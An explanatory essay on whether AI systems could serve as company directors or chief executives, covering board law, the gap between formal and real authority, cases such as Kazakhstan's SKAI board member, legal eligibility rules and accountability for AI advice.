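# AI systems as company directors and chief executives, and how much weight their judgement should get

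## What do boards and chief executives do, and what would it mean for an AI to do it?

An AI director is an AI system whose vote counts in a company's board decisions. An AI chief executive is a system that makes the decisions a chief executive would make, whoever holds the legal title. Whether an AI could do either job at a major company depends on what the job involves, and so does the evidence that would justify giving its judgement more weight as it improves. What the two jobs involve is less obvious from outside than their titles suggest.

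### Shareholders, the board and the chief executive

Company law varies by country, but the US state of Delaware is a common reference point. Most of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, are incorporated there, and many other jurisdictions follow its rules on directors' duties.

Shareholders put up a company's capital, but they do not run the company. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a reference note for lawyers, lists two fundamental rights of shareholders, which are to elect directors and to sell their shares. They also get a say on a few fundamental transactions. In 2015 a Delaware court ruled that shareholders could not rewrite a company's by-laws to let themselves appoint and remove its officers (its senior managers), even if they had the votes, because that choice belongs to the board. But under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation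 Law*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without a reason.

The board holds ultimate responsibility for the company. It appoints and supervises the officers, and makes the largest decisions itself, such as whether to sell the business. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, give a fuller list of the board's duties. These duties include guiding strategy, reviewing annual budgets, and selecting, monitoring and, when necessary, replacing the chief executive. They also include tying executives' pay to the company's longer-term interests, deciding how much risk to accept, and overseeing the accounts and the systems meant to keep the company within the law.

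The chief executive runs the company day to day, under authority that the board has delegated. In practice, the chief executive proposes the strategy as well as carrying it out, so most of what a board votes on starts with management.

In the large US companies of the S&P 500 index, the chief executive usually sits on the board. On 65% of boards, the chief executive is the only member who does not count as independent, according to Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive search firm that compiles board statistics from company filings. In 39% of the companies, the chief executive also chairs the board. Some other countries separate the two roles more sharply, with a supervisory board of outsiders, often including employee representatives, above a management board of executives.

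### Votes, independence and duties

Directors exercise their power by voting as a group. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors must attend for a meeting to count, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of eleven, then, six directors make a valid meeting, and four of those six can commit the company. The board can also act without meeting if every director consents in writing. Directors normally have one vote each, but a company's founding charter can give some directors more voting power than others. So the law already has a way to adjust the weight of a director's vote, at least for people. (Whether an AI may hold a seat at all is a separate legal question, and Delaware requires directors to be natural persons.)

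An independent director does not work for the company and has no close business, family or other ties to it or its managers. The average S&P 500 board has 10.7 directors, of whom 9.2 are independent. Independent directors are most valuable when managers' interests may differ from the company's, as with executive pay or a takeover bid in which the managers would lose their jobs. If management chose an AI director's maker and the supplier of its data, the board would have reason to doubt the AI's independence, even though it has no salary or family to compromise it.

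A board observer attends meetings and can speak but has no vote. In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Hardiman, 2019), a US federal appeals court explained how this differs from being a director. Investors who had lost money on a share offering sued two observers, arguing that they performed functions similar to a director's. The company's offering document had warned that the two might "significantly influence" the board's decisions. The court still found for the observers, because they could not vote, their loyalties lay with the investment bank that had chosen them, and shareholders could not vote them out. One of the three judges dissented.

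Directors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and with loyalty to the company. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, explains both parts. Care means making informed decisions, so directors must critically review the relevant information and not blindly accept management's version. Loyalty means putting the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of one's own. It rules out both unfair deals in which the director has a stake and breaking the law to make a profit.

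Delaware's courts enforce directors' duty of loyalty more strictly than their duty of care. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith. Directors breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, and even then a company's charter can excuse them from paying damages, but it cannot do so for disloyalty. The duty of care is fairly easy to apply to an AI, because one can check what material it processed and whether it identified the problems. The duty of loyalty is harder to apply, because it assumes a director with personal interests to set aside and something to lose by failing to do so.

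### Why directors know less than managers

Outside directors work part-time. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) cites a survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, a US membership body, in which independent directors' time in the role had grown over a decade from under 250 hours a year to over 300. Full boards of S&P 500 companies meet about seven times a year, in addition to committee meetings.

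Chief executives spend far more time on the company than directors do. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria had the assistants of 27 chief executives of large companies log their bosses' time in 15-minute blocks for three months, and found that the executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week (Fortune, 2018). At that rate, a chief executive works a director's annual 300 hours in under five weeks. Nine independent directors at 300 hours each work 2,700 hours a year, which one chief executive exceeds in about 43 weeks, and the directors spend much of their time reading the same papers. The figures come from different samples and years, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

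Directors mostly lack their own sources of information, which makes their shortage of time more damaging. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, describes how management decides what the board sees, in what form and with what framing. Directors ask questions and sometimes hire a consultant, but they may rely on what management tells them unless something looks wrong. Larcker and colleagues blame this arrangement for a long record of boards that did not understand the risks their managers were taking. They also cite a study from about twenty years earlier by the accounting firm Deloitte, which found a mismatch between the information directors considered important to performance and the information they received.

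In their account, AI could narrow the gap by letting a director search the company's data and public sources directly. The director could compare a proposal with what competitors had done, or test its assumptions, during the discussion instead of waiting for management to commission an analysis between meetings.

The same paper gives good reasons to doubt that this will be simple. Companies that have greatly increased the flow of information to directors report that preparation takes longer, because everyone expects more of a director who has seen more, although software vendors promise to cut it from hours to seconds. Executives can also use the tools to rehearse a presentation against an AI that looks for its weak points, which might improve their proposals or only make them harder to challenge. Directors have to follow up any warning sign they find, so a system that produces many could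 increase the board's liability, and company lawyers may prefer to restrict access to some of the data. Larcker and colleagues also ask at what point directors with this much access become managers. When they were writing, in early 2025, AI models made arithmetic errors and sometimes gave an answer when they should have indicated that they had none.

Larcker and colleagues did not measure how directors perform with and without AI, so all of this is informed argument. Their case also depends heavily on what the AI can access. A system that reads only the papers prepared for the meeting can catch contradictions in them, but it has no information about what management left out. An AI can reduce the board's dependence on management only if management does not control the AI's access to the company's records.

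### From research tool to chief executive

Most current proposals involve language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and reason in words. An agent is a language model that is given a goal and tools, such as email, a web browser or a company's payment system, and acts over many steps without a person directing each one. A language model that receives the board papers and returns an opinion could do a version of a director's job. A chief executive's job needs an agent, because it includes carrying out decisions.

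There are several roles that an AI could have in running a company. In ascending order of official power, they are:

- A research tool answers the questions that a director or executive asks. It might summarise the board papers or find out what rivals paid for similar acquisitions, and people draw the conclusions.
- An AI adviser gives directors or executives analysis or recommendations, for instance that the company should turn down a particular merger. It has no vote.
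- A non-voting observer has a standing place at board meetings, where it follows the discussion and contributes to it. VITAL in Hong Kong and Aiden Insight in Abu Dhabi, which Kole, in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, describes as AI board members, both joined their boards without a vote.
- An AI director has a vote that counts.
- An AI chief executive makes the running decisions of the whole company, subject to the board.

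The last step is much larger than the ones before it. An AI director would be one of about ten board members, would act only a handful of times a year, and would mostly judge proposals that other people had written. An AI chief executive would have to come up with the proposals and act on them every day, and nobody could outvote it between board meetings. It would also have to deal with staff and customers. In the research that Fortune reported, Porter and Nohria concluded that a chief executive's work depends above all on meeting people in person, so a company run by an AI would probably still need a person for part of the work.

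### Formal and real authority

The order of that list reflects official power, which can differ a great deal from actual influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard account of the difference. It distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over it. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but will "rubber-stamp" the subordinate's proposal if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. The subordinate then has real authority. The paper's first example of such a pair is a board and its management.

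Suppose a board of eleven people uses an AI adviser on acquisitions. Over three years the board considers forty proposals, and each time the directors vote as the AI recommended. The minutes record only the directors' votes, but if the directors would have voted the other way had the AI recommended it, the AI was making the company's acquisition decisions. An AI director with one vote alongside ten independent-minded people would have less power, because its vote would change the result only when the other ten split five against five.

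But agreement alone does not prove that the adviser controlled the decisions, because the directors might have reached the same forty conclusions unaided. Better evidence comes from cases where directors held a different view and dropped it once they saw the recommendation.

Aghion and Tirole put the logic into a small model, and it helps to explain how control can shift without anyone choosing to shift it. Let *E* be the chance that the boss (here, the board) learns enough to judge the options alone, and *e* the chance that the subordinate does. The best option is worth *B* to the board. The option that the subordinate prefers is worth only α*B* on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two sides' aims agree. If the board keeps the right to decide, its expected payoff is

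*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of finding out. The first term covers the cases in which the board is informed and picks its own best option. The second covers those in which only the subordinate is informed and the board accepts the proposal. If neither side is informed, nothing happens.

In an invented example, a board properly investigates a fifth of the proposals (*E* = 0.2) and an AI adviser is well informed on 90% of them (*e* = 0.9). The AI's recommendation then settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all decisions. The board's benefit from investigating a little more is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*, which is 0.28*B* if α is 0.8 and about 0.10*B* if α and *e* are both 0.95. As the adviser gets better, the board gains less from checking its work, and a sensible board with seven meetings a year will check less. However, a more capable AI has a higher *e* but not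 necessarily a higher α, and a board that mistakes one for the other will cut back its checks too early.

Aghion and Tirole assume that subordinates put in less effort when the boss interferes, because they care about getting their own projects through. This is one of the model's main reasons for delegating, but it fits an AI poorly, since it is not clear that an AI system would put in less effort. Their other observations, that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or a decision is urgent, apply better.

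Courts tend to look at formal powers. In the observers' case, the trial judge had reasoned that the observers "arguably had more influence than any individual board member", who has only a single vote. The appeals court disagreed, and Hardiman cited an earlier case in which the plaintiffs said that a company's directors would have organised its sales in any way the defendant advised. The court in that case held that the directors relied heavily on the defendant but were still in charge. An economist would want to know what happened when the directors and the defendant disagreed. These two approaches can lead to very different conclusions about a system like VITAL, which had no vote even though, as Kole recounts, the board had agreed not to make investments without its corroboration.

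A board that appointed an AI chief executive would be delegating openly, and the important question would be how easily it could take the power back. Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement, "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can step in afterwards but loses something by doing so. The boss then intervenes only when they expect to lose more by leaving the subordinate alone. A board that kept the right to switch off its AI chief executive, but had no person ready to take over, would lose a great deal by stepping in, so it would tolerate a good deal of bad management first.

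## Which companies have given an AI a seat or a title, and what did it do?

Companies have announced AI board members and AI chief executives since 2014. In most of these cases the system had no vote, or had a title with no known power, and nearly all the public information comes from the company itself. The case that goes furthest is SKAI, a system that Kazakhstan's government elected to the board of its sovereign wealth fund in September 2025. The fund announced that SKAI would vote, and its chief executive later claimed that SKAI had done so.

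### Early appointments, 2014 to 2024

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced in 2014 that it had put VITAL on its board. VITAL was a program that analysed data about life-science companies to help the firm choose investments. It had no vote, but the board agreed not to invest without its corroboration, which worked much like a veto. This gave VITAL more power to block investments than a single vote usually would, but it could not start one, and the directors could have dropped the agreement at any time.

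In 2016, Tieto, a Finnish IT company, appointed an AI called Alicia T. to the leadership team of a new unit for data-driven businesses and announced that the system could vote. The team managed one part of the company, well below the board, so even a real vote there would not have made Alicia T. a director.

Two companies each gave an AI the title of chief executive in 2022. NetDragon, a Chinese video game company, named a virtual character called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. It expected Tang Yu to speed up routine work and supply the board with data and analysis. Dictador, a rum brand, gave the title to Mika, a humanoid robot whose reported tasks included finding potential customers and choosing artists to design bottles. People at Dictador still made decisions such as hiring and firing. Neither company has shown that its system made a chief executive's decisions.

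In 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created the post of AI observer for Aiden Insight, a product of the local technology company G42. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), from the Central Asian law firm Unicase, describes Aiden as following the board's discussion in real time, picking out themes and offering analysis and proposals. The title "observer" is more accurate than the earlier titles, since Aiden has no vote.

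### SKAI's appointment

Samruk-Kazyna manages the Kazakh state's holdings in oil and gas, mining, railways, energy and telecommunications. The government is its only shareholder and can appoint and dismiss its directors, and the Prime Minister chairs the board. The government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board on 26 September 2025. According to Ospanov, the fund notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director. It then presented the system to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana. Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes a digital independent member "with voting rights". Marabai (2025) reports in the Euronews article *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that those rights cover strategic and financial decisions.

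SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. The fund gave it the board's decisions since 2008, the regulations that apply to the fund, and other accumulated documents. The fund also mentioned "appropriate training", but didn't explain whether it had trained the model on those papers or only let the model search them. Training it to reproduce seventeen years of decisions would tend to make it favour whatever the board used to favour, including mistakes. With search, it could flag a proposal that resembles one that lost money, but only if the files also show how the old decisions turned out.

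SKAI's independence is also open to doubt. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's own portfolio, and its information about the fund comes from the fund's papers. Samruk-Kazyna said it chose this set-up for security, since no data leaves the country. But a board that wanted a check on its managers would need to know who selects the documents and who can change the system's instructions, and the announcement includes neither detail.

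### The first meeting

SKAI first took part in a board meeting on 17 October 2025. It appears on screen as a young woman in a jacket with Kazakh patterns, and the board's human members are all men, according to *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), an Al Jazeera feature republished by Dominican Republic Post.

The agenda covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. In the fund's account, Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the Prime Minister raised his earlier instructions to support Kazakh producers. SKAI supplied figures showing that purchases from these producers were 75% higher than in the same period of 2024, up from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge (well over a billion dollars). It also estimated that purchases would far exceed the plan for the year, helped by a large order for locomotives.

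The percentage is right, but one of the other numbers looks wrong. The fund reports 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, up from 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier, and 414 contracts can hardly cover 516 suppliers. The government's version, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, gives the same figures. This may be a typing error in a press release that SKAI had nothing to do with. Still, if the supplier counts are correct, the fund spent 75% more with slightly fewer producers, and a director might have asked why.

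None of this required a vote. Managers normally present procurement figures themselves, and neither account describes SKAI deciding anything. The evidence that it voted is a statement by Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, that SKAI "voted on all the items" (Birchall 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*, Fortune).

Zhakupov had earlier called the appointment "a quantum leap", while Fergana News, a site that covers Central Asia, asked whether it was just a publicity stunt. The suspicion is reasonable because Kazakhstan was promoting itself as a centre for AI. It had created an AI ministry in 2025, and Tokayev declared 2026 the Year of Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. But SKAI's involvement continued after the publicity around its first meeting.

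### How much could SKAI's vote matter?

SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election and the end of 2025, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report. The chapter attributes all directors' absences, including SKAI's, to "objective reasons". The board considered 79 items at 21 meetings over the whole year. At that average rate, SKAI would have considered about 23 items.

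The board decides by simple majority. With six people and SKAI voting, a proposal needs four votes, so SKAI changes the result only when the people split three against three. (An eighth member joined in late December but attended no meetings that year.)

Suppose that each of the six people approves a typical proposal with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance of an even split is then

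20 × 0.9³ × 0.1³ ≈ 1.5%,

where 20 is the number of ways to choose which three of the six approve. That is about one item in 69. Over 23 items, there is roughly a 29% chance that SKAI would have had the deciding vote even once. The real chance is probably lower, because directors discuss the papers together, and these directors all owe their seats to the same government.

So it is unsurprising that no public account describes SKAI casting a deciding vote, and this does not show that its vote was fake. It would be more useful to know how often SKAI voted against the majority and whether any director changed position after seeing its analysis. The annual report lists SKAI's attendance but not its votes.

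SKAI may end up with more influence outside the boardroom than in it. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, part of its sustainability reporting, describes more than 35 agents for tasks such as procurement, legal support and investment, all on a shared platform called SKAI Assistant. The fund plans to extend them to the companies it owns, and within two years it wants AI to support as many as 70% of decisions. "Support" could mean a summary, or it could mean a recommendation that managers always accept. If managers always accept the recommendations, the agents would have real authority over far more decisions than one board vote in seven could affect.

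### The legal dispute

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, like Delaware's law, explicitly requires directors to be natural persons. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator considers SKAI's appointment a breach of national law. Samruk-Kazyna defended the appointment in a letter to an association of minority shareholders, citing the separate law that governs the fund, under which its sole shareholder elects the chair and members of the board.

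Ospanov gives good reasons to doubt this defence. The provision determines who elects the directors, but not who is eligible. The fund's own law also leaves general company law in force except where it sets a different rule, and it sets none on eligibility. If the power to elect were enough, the government might be able to elect another company to the board, which Kazakhstan's company law also forbids. The fund's position became harder to defend when Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a later page of its sustainability reporting, based the criteria for choosing directors on the law on joint-stock companies, which requires directors to be natural persons.

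A second problem is that directors may not delegate their functions to anyone else. Ospanov warns that SKAI's votes could break this rule, because somebody has to upload the papers, set up its participation and sign a ballot when the board votes in writing. This matters in practice because 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 took place by absentee voting. The law is also unclear on whether SKAI counts towards a quorum, the minimum number of directors who must take part.

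Ospanov does not dispute the government's decision to appoint SKAI, but warns that someone could ask a court to overturn the board's later decisions. Only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against the decision, can bring such a case. The government chose SKAI and is the sole shareholder, so a lawsuit seems unlikely while it supports the experiment. But the board's decisions include large bond issues and purchases of stakes in other companies, so Ospanov recommends that investors consider asking for a written promise that they will be compensated if a court finds that SKAI's participation invalidated a decision.

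Official descriptions of SKAI have become more modest since the announcement. The sustainability page lists four independent directors, all of them people, and SKAI simply as a member. In 2026 the fund's railway company filed a draft listing document with the Hong Kong stock exchange. Its section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", meant to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. The section doesn't mention a vote or independence, though this does not establish that SKAI has lost its vote. The description is probably more careful than the one in the fund's publicity, because misleading statements in a listing document can have legal consequences.

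### After the arrests at the fund

On 11 November 2026 anti-corruption officers detained Zhakupov and the head of the national railway company on suspicion of a corruption-related offence (*Samruk-Kazyna*, The Times of Central Asia). Three weeks later the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, to run the fund. At a meeting that day, Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors and ordered a package of reforms within a month (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). He also objected that 57% of the fund's non-competitive procurement came from deals between companies in its own group. The fund writes the procurement rules, does the buying and checks compliance, which Tokayev called a clear conflict of interest.

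The fund had put SKAI on the board to increase transparency, and SKAI's first presentation was about procurement. But it presented figures on how much the fund bought from Kazakh producers, which could not have shown whether the contracts were fair. SKAI may have identified the problem at a later meeting and been ignored, or it may never have received the relevant records. Nobody outside the fund can tell which, because SKAI's recommendations are not public. The reforms could end the pilot before anyone has assessed it.

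### AI advisers in boardrooms today

Most boards that use AI have not given it a vote. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Birchall cites a report in The Times that directors and executives use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material before important meetings and reduce the effect of their biases. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi, has an AI adviser called MAIA.

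At most companies, AI does more ordinary work. Joanne McEnteggart is an executive at IQ-EQ, which administers around 30,000 board meetings a year in 25 countries. She told Birchall that AI mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes, although this has already changed how some directors prepare. One long-standing acquaintance, she said, had begun asking questions they would never have asked before.

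Diligent, which makes software for boards, sells a more ambitious product that it calls an AI Board Member. Its chief executive, Brian Stafford, told Birchall that customers use AI to argue with them. One chief executive has it play an activist investor, a shareholder who buys a stake to press for changes. A director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks it to argue against every deal, so that board members don't have to attack a colleague's proposal. Other customers want expertise their boards lack, for instance on the Middle East or sustainability. Another chief executive, half joking, wanted to replace a couple of directors with the system and asked if it could cost half as much as they did, to "make them nervous".

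These are a vendor's anecdotes about its own customers, so they are weak evidence of how well the product works. But they show that some chief executives see an AI adviser as a way to put pressure on the board. That should worry directors, especially when the chief executive also chooses and configures the AI.

McEnteggart also mentions that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. If the directors are evenly split and adopt whatever the AI recommends, the AI has decided the matter even though it has no vote. On the public evidence, these unnamed AI advisers have had more real authority than SKAI.

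Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has an AI agent for parts of his job. This is very different from making an AI the chief executive, because he can ignore the agent. But he also controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the board is in a weak position to overrule him. If he adopted one of the agent's recommendations without much thought, it would therefore face less resistance than at most large companies.

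A few other boards may have gone as far as Samruk-Kazyna. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, told Birchall that some boards have given a bot a seat and a vote, but called this "very uncommon".

### What directors report in surveys

Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and chief financial officers. Birchall reports that 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should keep making as AI improves. A random sample of 400 people would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The margin is wider if only some of the 400 were directors, and the company's contacts may be more interested in AI than directors in general.

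A board that is reviewing which decisions to reserve for people might decide to reserve them all. The figure is therefore evidence that many boards are discussing the issue, but it does not show that half are preparing to hand decisions over.

Pippa Begg, chief executive of Board Intelligence, expects that AI could eventually sit in on meetings and interrupt when it disagrees, but she calls giving it a formal legal vote "a dangerous leap". She may well be right, but her company sells to directors, so it has a commercial interest in their taking AI seriously and perhaps also in reassuring them that AI will not replace them.

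## Does the law allow an AI to be a director or chief executive?

An AI cannot be a company director in Delaware, the UK or Germany, although legislators there wrote the rules on directors without AI in mind. The law on chief executives is less clear. A Delaware company could probably let an AI make most of a chief executive's decisions, as long as people stayed responsible for them. If the company's shares are listed in the US, a person must still certify its accounts.

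### Who may sit on a board

The Delaware Code requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. Companies can add qualifications in their charter or by-laws, but the Code does not let them drop this one. Suppose a Delaware board of ten people gave an AI an eleventh seat, and a proposal passed six to five with the AI in the majority. Legally, the vote would be tied at five to five, so the proposal would have failed, and a shareholder could ask a court to rule that it failed.

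UK law is more permissive. The *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one director to be a natural person. According to the official notes, any legal person, including another company, can fill the other seats. An AI cannot own property or be a party to a lawsuit, so it is not a legal person and cannot take a seat itself. But a company that holds a seat could let an AI decide how it votes, which is the closest any of the three legal systems comes to permitting an AI director.

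The UK may stop allowing companies to serve as directors of other companies. In 2015 Parliament passed a ban on these corporate directors, with narrow exceptions. *Appointing and resigning company directors*, an undated guide from the law firm Burness Paull, describes the ban as not yet in force, but the government could activate it without a new Act.

Germany is one of the countries with a supervisory board above a management board. The Stock Corporation Act, in the text reproduced by ZAAR, a labour law research centre in Munich, restricts the management board to natural persons with full legal capacity. The Act has the same rule for the supervisory board, whose members also may not get anyone else to do the job for them. (Kazakhstan's similar rule is the reason for the dispute over SKAI's seat.)

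Shareholders could try to get round these rules by electing a person who promises to vote as the AI recommends. That person would legally be the director, and keeping the promise would breach their duties, because directors have to use their own judgement. UK law also recognises "shadow directors", people whose instructions a board is accustomed to following, and can hold them to a director's duties. An AI cannot be a shadow director because it isn't a person, but a shareholder or software supplier who controlled the AI's instructions might be one, unless a court accepted that they had only given professional advice.

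### The chief executive

Delaware has no rule that officers must be natural persons, and the Code leaves their titles, duties and terms to the by-laws or the board. This may not be enough to let an AI serve, because the Code's section on officers is written for people who can resign and sign share certificates, and "person" in Delaware law ordinarily covers human beings and organisations but not software. It is therefore uncertain whether a board could validly give an AI the title of chief executive.

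A company wouldn't need to give an AI the title of chief executive to have it make many of the decisions. Delaware law requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, which lets directors leave the running of the company to others. They could appoint a person as chief executive and have that person leave prices, budgets and hiring to an AI.

Directors may delegate, but they may not give up their power to direct the company. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder objected to a chief executive's contract that promised a large payout if the board unreasonably interfered with the running of the company. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the contract, reasoning that an informed decision to delegate is itself a business judgement. A board could make a similar case for handing operations to an AI, especially if the board could take them back. Its case would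 be weaker if it had agreed never to overrule the AI, or had dismissed everyone who could take over from the AI.

German law leaves less room for an AI chief executive. A German chief executive sits on the management board, usually as its chair, so the rule that board members must be natural persons applies to the job as well. The management board must also run the company on its own responsibility, which would make it hard for its members to merely sign off on an AI's decisions.

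For companies listed in the US, the main obstacle to an AI chief executive is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The principal executive officer, or whoever performs similar functions, must sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. They confirm that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls. Nobody else can sign for them under a power of attorney. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to twenty.

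These provisions don't expressly require a human, but they make little sense without one. A listed company run by an AI would therefore have to name a person as its principal executive officer. That person would risk prison over accounts shaped by decisions they had not made, so they would have good reason to demand access to the AI's records and the power to stop it. A company could also find someone willing to sign without looking, but the Act punishes that kind of certificate. Private companies mostly avoid these requirements, so a large private company could go further in letting an AI run it.

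### Relying on an AI's advice

Directors can use AI as an adviser without any change in the law, but it is less clear how much protection they get if the advice is wrong. Delaware "fully" protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on any other person, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company selected that person with reasonable care.

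An AI's output is hard to fit into this list because an AI is not an officer, an employee or a "person" with expert competence. Directors have a better claim if the finance chief uses the AI, checks the result and presents it as their own report, because the directors are then relying on an officer. They might also argue that an AI analysis stored in the company's files is a company record, but a court could reasonably answer that storing an opinion does not make it reliable. California's statute raises the same difficulty because, according to the legal publishing site JD Supra, it covers only statements from specified kinds of people, such as officers, lawyers and accountants.

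Directors can also invoke the business judgment rule, which makes the list less important. The rule's protection depends on how they reached their decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. They relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had seen neither the merger documents nor a valuation study. Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. It did not accept the talk as a report they could rely on, partly because the chief executive had not known enough about the deal either.

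A board that approved an acquisition because an AI answered "buy" would be in much the same position as Trans Union's board. If the directors had read the AI's analysis, questioned its assumptions and compared it with other evidence, the rule would probably protect their own judgement, though not the AI's, even if the deal failed.

Bana and Julka of the International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' organisation, reach a similar conclusion in *The rise of AI board members* (2026). They report that some scholars would treat AI output like advice from outside experts. In their account, most legal systems let an AI analyse and forecast, but leave the decision and the duties of care and loyalty with human directors. The AI does not have to be fully explainable, but directors must oversee how the company selects, trains and validates it, and must know enough to challenge its output.

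This is sensible, but it gives directors an incentive to follow the AI. If a director overrules it and turns out to be wrong, the shareholders' lawyers can use its written warning against them. Had the director followed bad advice instead, they could show that the board consulted a capable system. Even if the director would win in court either way, following the AI is easier to defend, so the law may push boards to agree with their AI adviser more often than its accuracy justifies.

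Better tools could also raise the standard of care. *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, suggests that once advanced analytics can predict many of the risks directors miss, it may become hard to defend excusing directors from liability unless they were grossly negligent. A board might then have to explain why it had not consulted an AI. A duty to consult an AI would not require the board to follow its advice, and even a duty to follow it would not give the AI a vote.

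### The accountability objection

The natural-person rule might look like an accident of drafting, but there is a serious argument for keeping it:

1. Anyone who holds a director's power must be answerable for how they use it.
2. To be answerable is to be someone whom others can sue, fine, disqualify or shame.
3. Nobody can do these things to an AI.
4. So an AI cannot properly be a director.

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee defends a version of this argument. Rhee calls an AI manager a "nonstarter" if it cannot fulfil a manager's core legal duty, and argues that no autonomous thing should operate a firm if the law cannot make it subject to duty and accountability. This leaves open whether the law could do so.

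The third premise is true today, but parts of it depend on rules that legislators could change. Companies can be sued because the law made them legal persons, and Rhee's earlier article *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2024) considers doing the same for a future AI with self-awareness and agency. But legal personhood alone would not help a shareholder who had lost money, because an AI with no assets could not pay damages. Somebody would have to fund the AI.

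Disqualifying an AI director is easier in that a company can switch it off more readily than it can remove a stubborn human director, but the scope of the ban is harder to set. A court that banned an AI director for approving a fraud would have to decide whether the ban covered that copy, every copy of the same model, or all of the supplier's products. A ban on one version might have little effect once the supplier released the next.

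Shame is the hardest to replace. Company insurance often pays when directors lose a lawsuit, and charters can excuse them from damages for carelessness, so fear for their reputation is probably much of what keeps them careful. We have no good reason to assume an AI has a comparable fear, so the best substitute is the reputation of whoever built or chose it.

The second premise is also open to question, because company law has not always required it. A UK company can be a director of another company, although nobody can imprison it or make it feel ashamed. The law allows this because the board must include at least one human being and because people run the corporate director. Parliament's vote to end the practice suggests that legislators were dissatisfied with it, but its survival shows that something can be a director without being able to feel shame.

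That leaves the first premise, which could mean either that the director must be personally answerable or that somebody must be answerable for each director's vote. The argument excludes AI altogether only under the first meaning. But shareholders who want compensation, and regulators who want to deter carelessness, could get much of what they need under the second. Most reform proposals are attempts to make somebody answerable for an AI director's votes.

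### Proposals to seat an AI or hire a firm

In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li makes the fullest case for AI directors. Li proposes that AI systems serve as independent directors, with duties of care and loyalty similar to those of people. Li borrows Eugene Volokh's argument about AI judges that society needs compassionate judgment, not necessarily compassionate judges. By analogy, an AI director would have to do what the law requires of loyal directors, but would not have to experience loyalty.

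In *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, a review of Li's article, University of Tennessee law professor Heminway (2026) explains that Li's AI directors would be a minority on the board, with a status somewhere between a human director and a tool. Legislators would have to drop the rule that directors must be natural persons and require a certain number of human directors. Li would also have them set voting rights, term limits and rules for renewing the AI's contract, and give shareholders a right to sue it.

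Li answers the accountability objection with a right to sue, but this is incomplete unless the law also specifies who pays. Judging an AI by its outputs is more promising. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks describes a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and apply objective standards in place of a mental state. A court could then ask whether a reasonable director would have approved a merger, for example, without having to establish what the AI intended.

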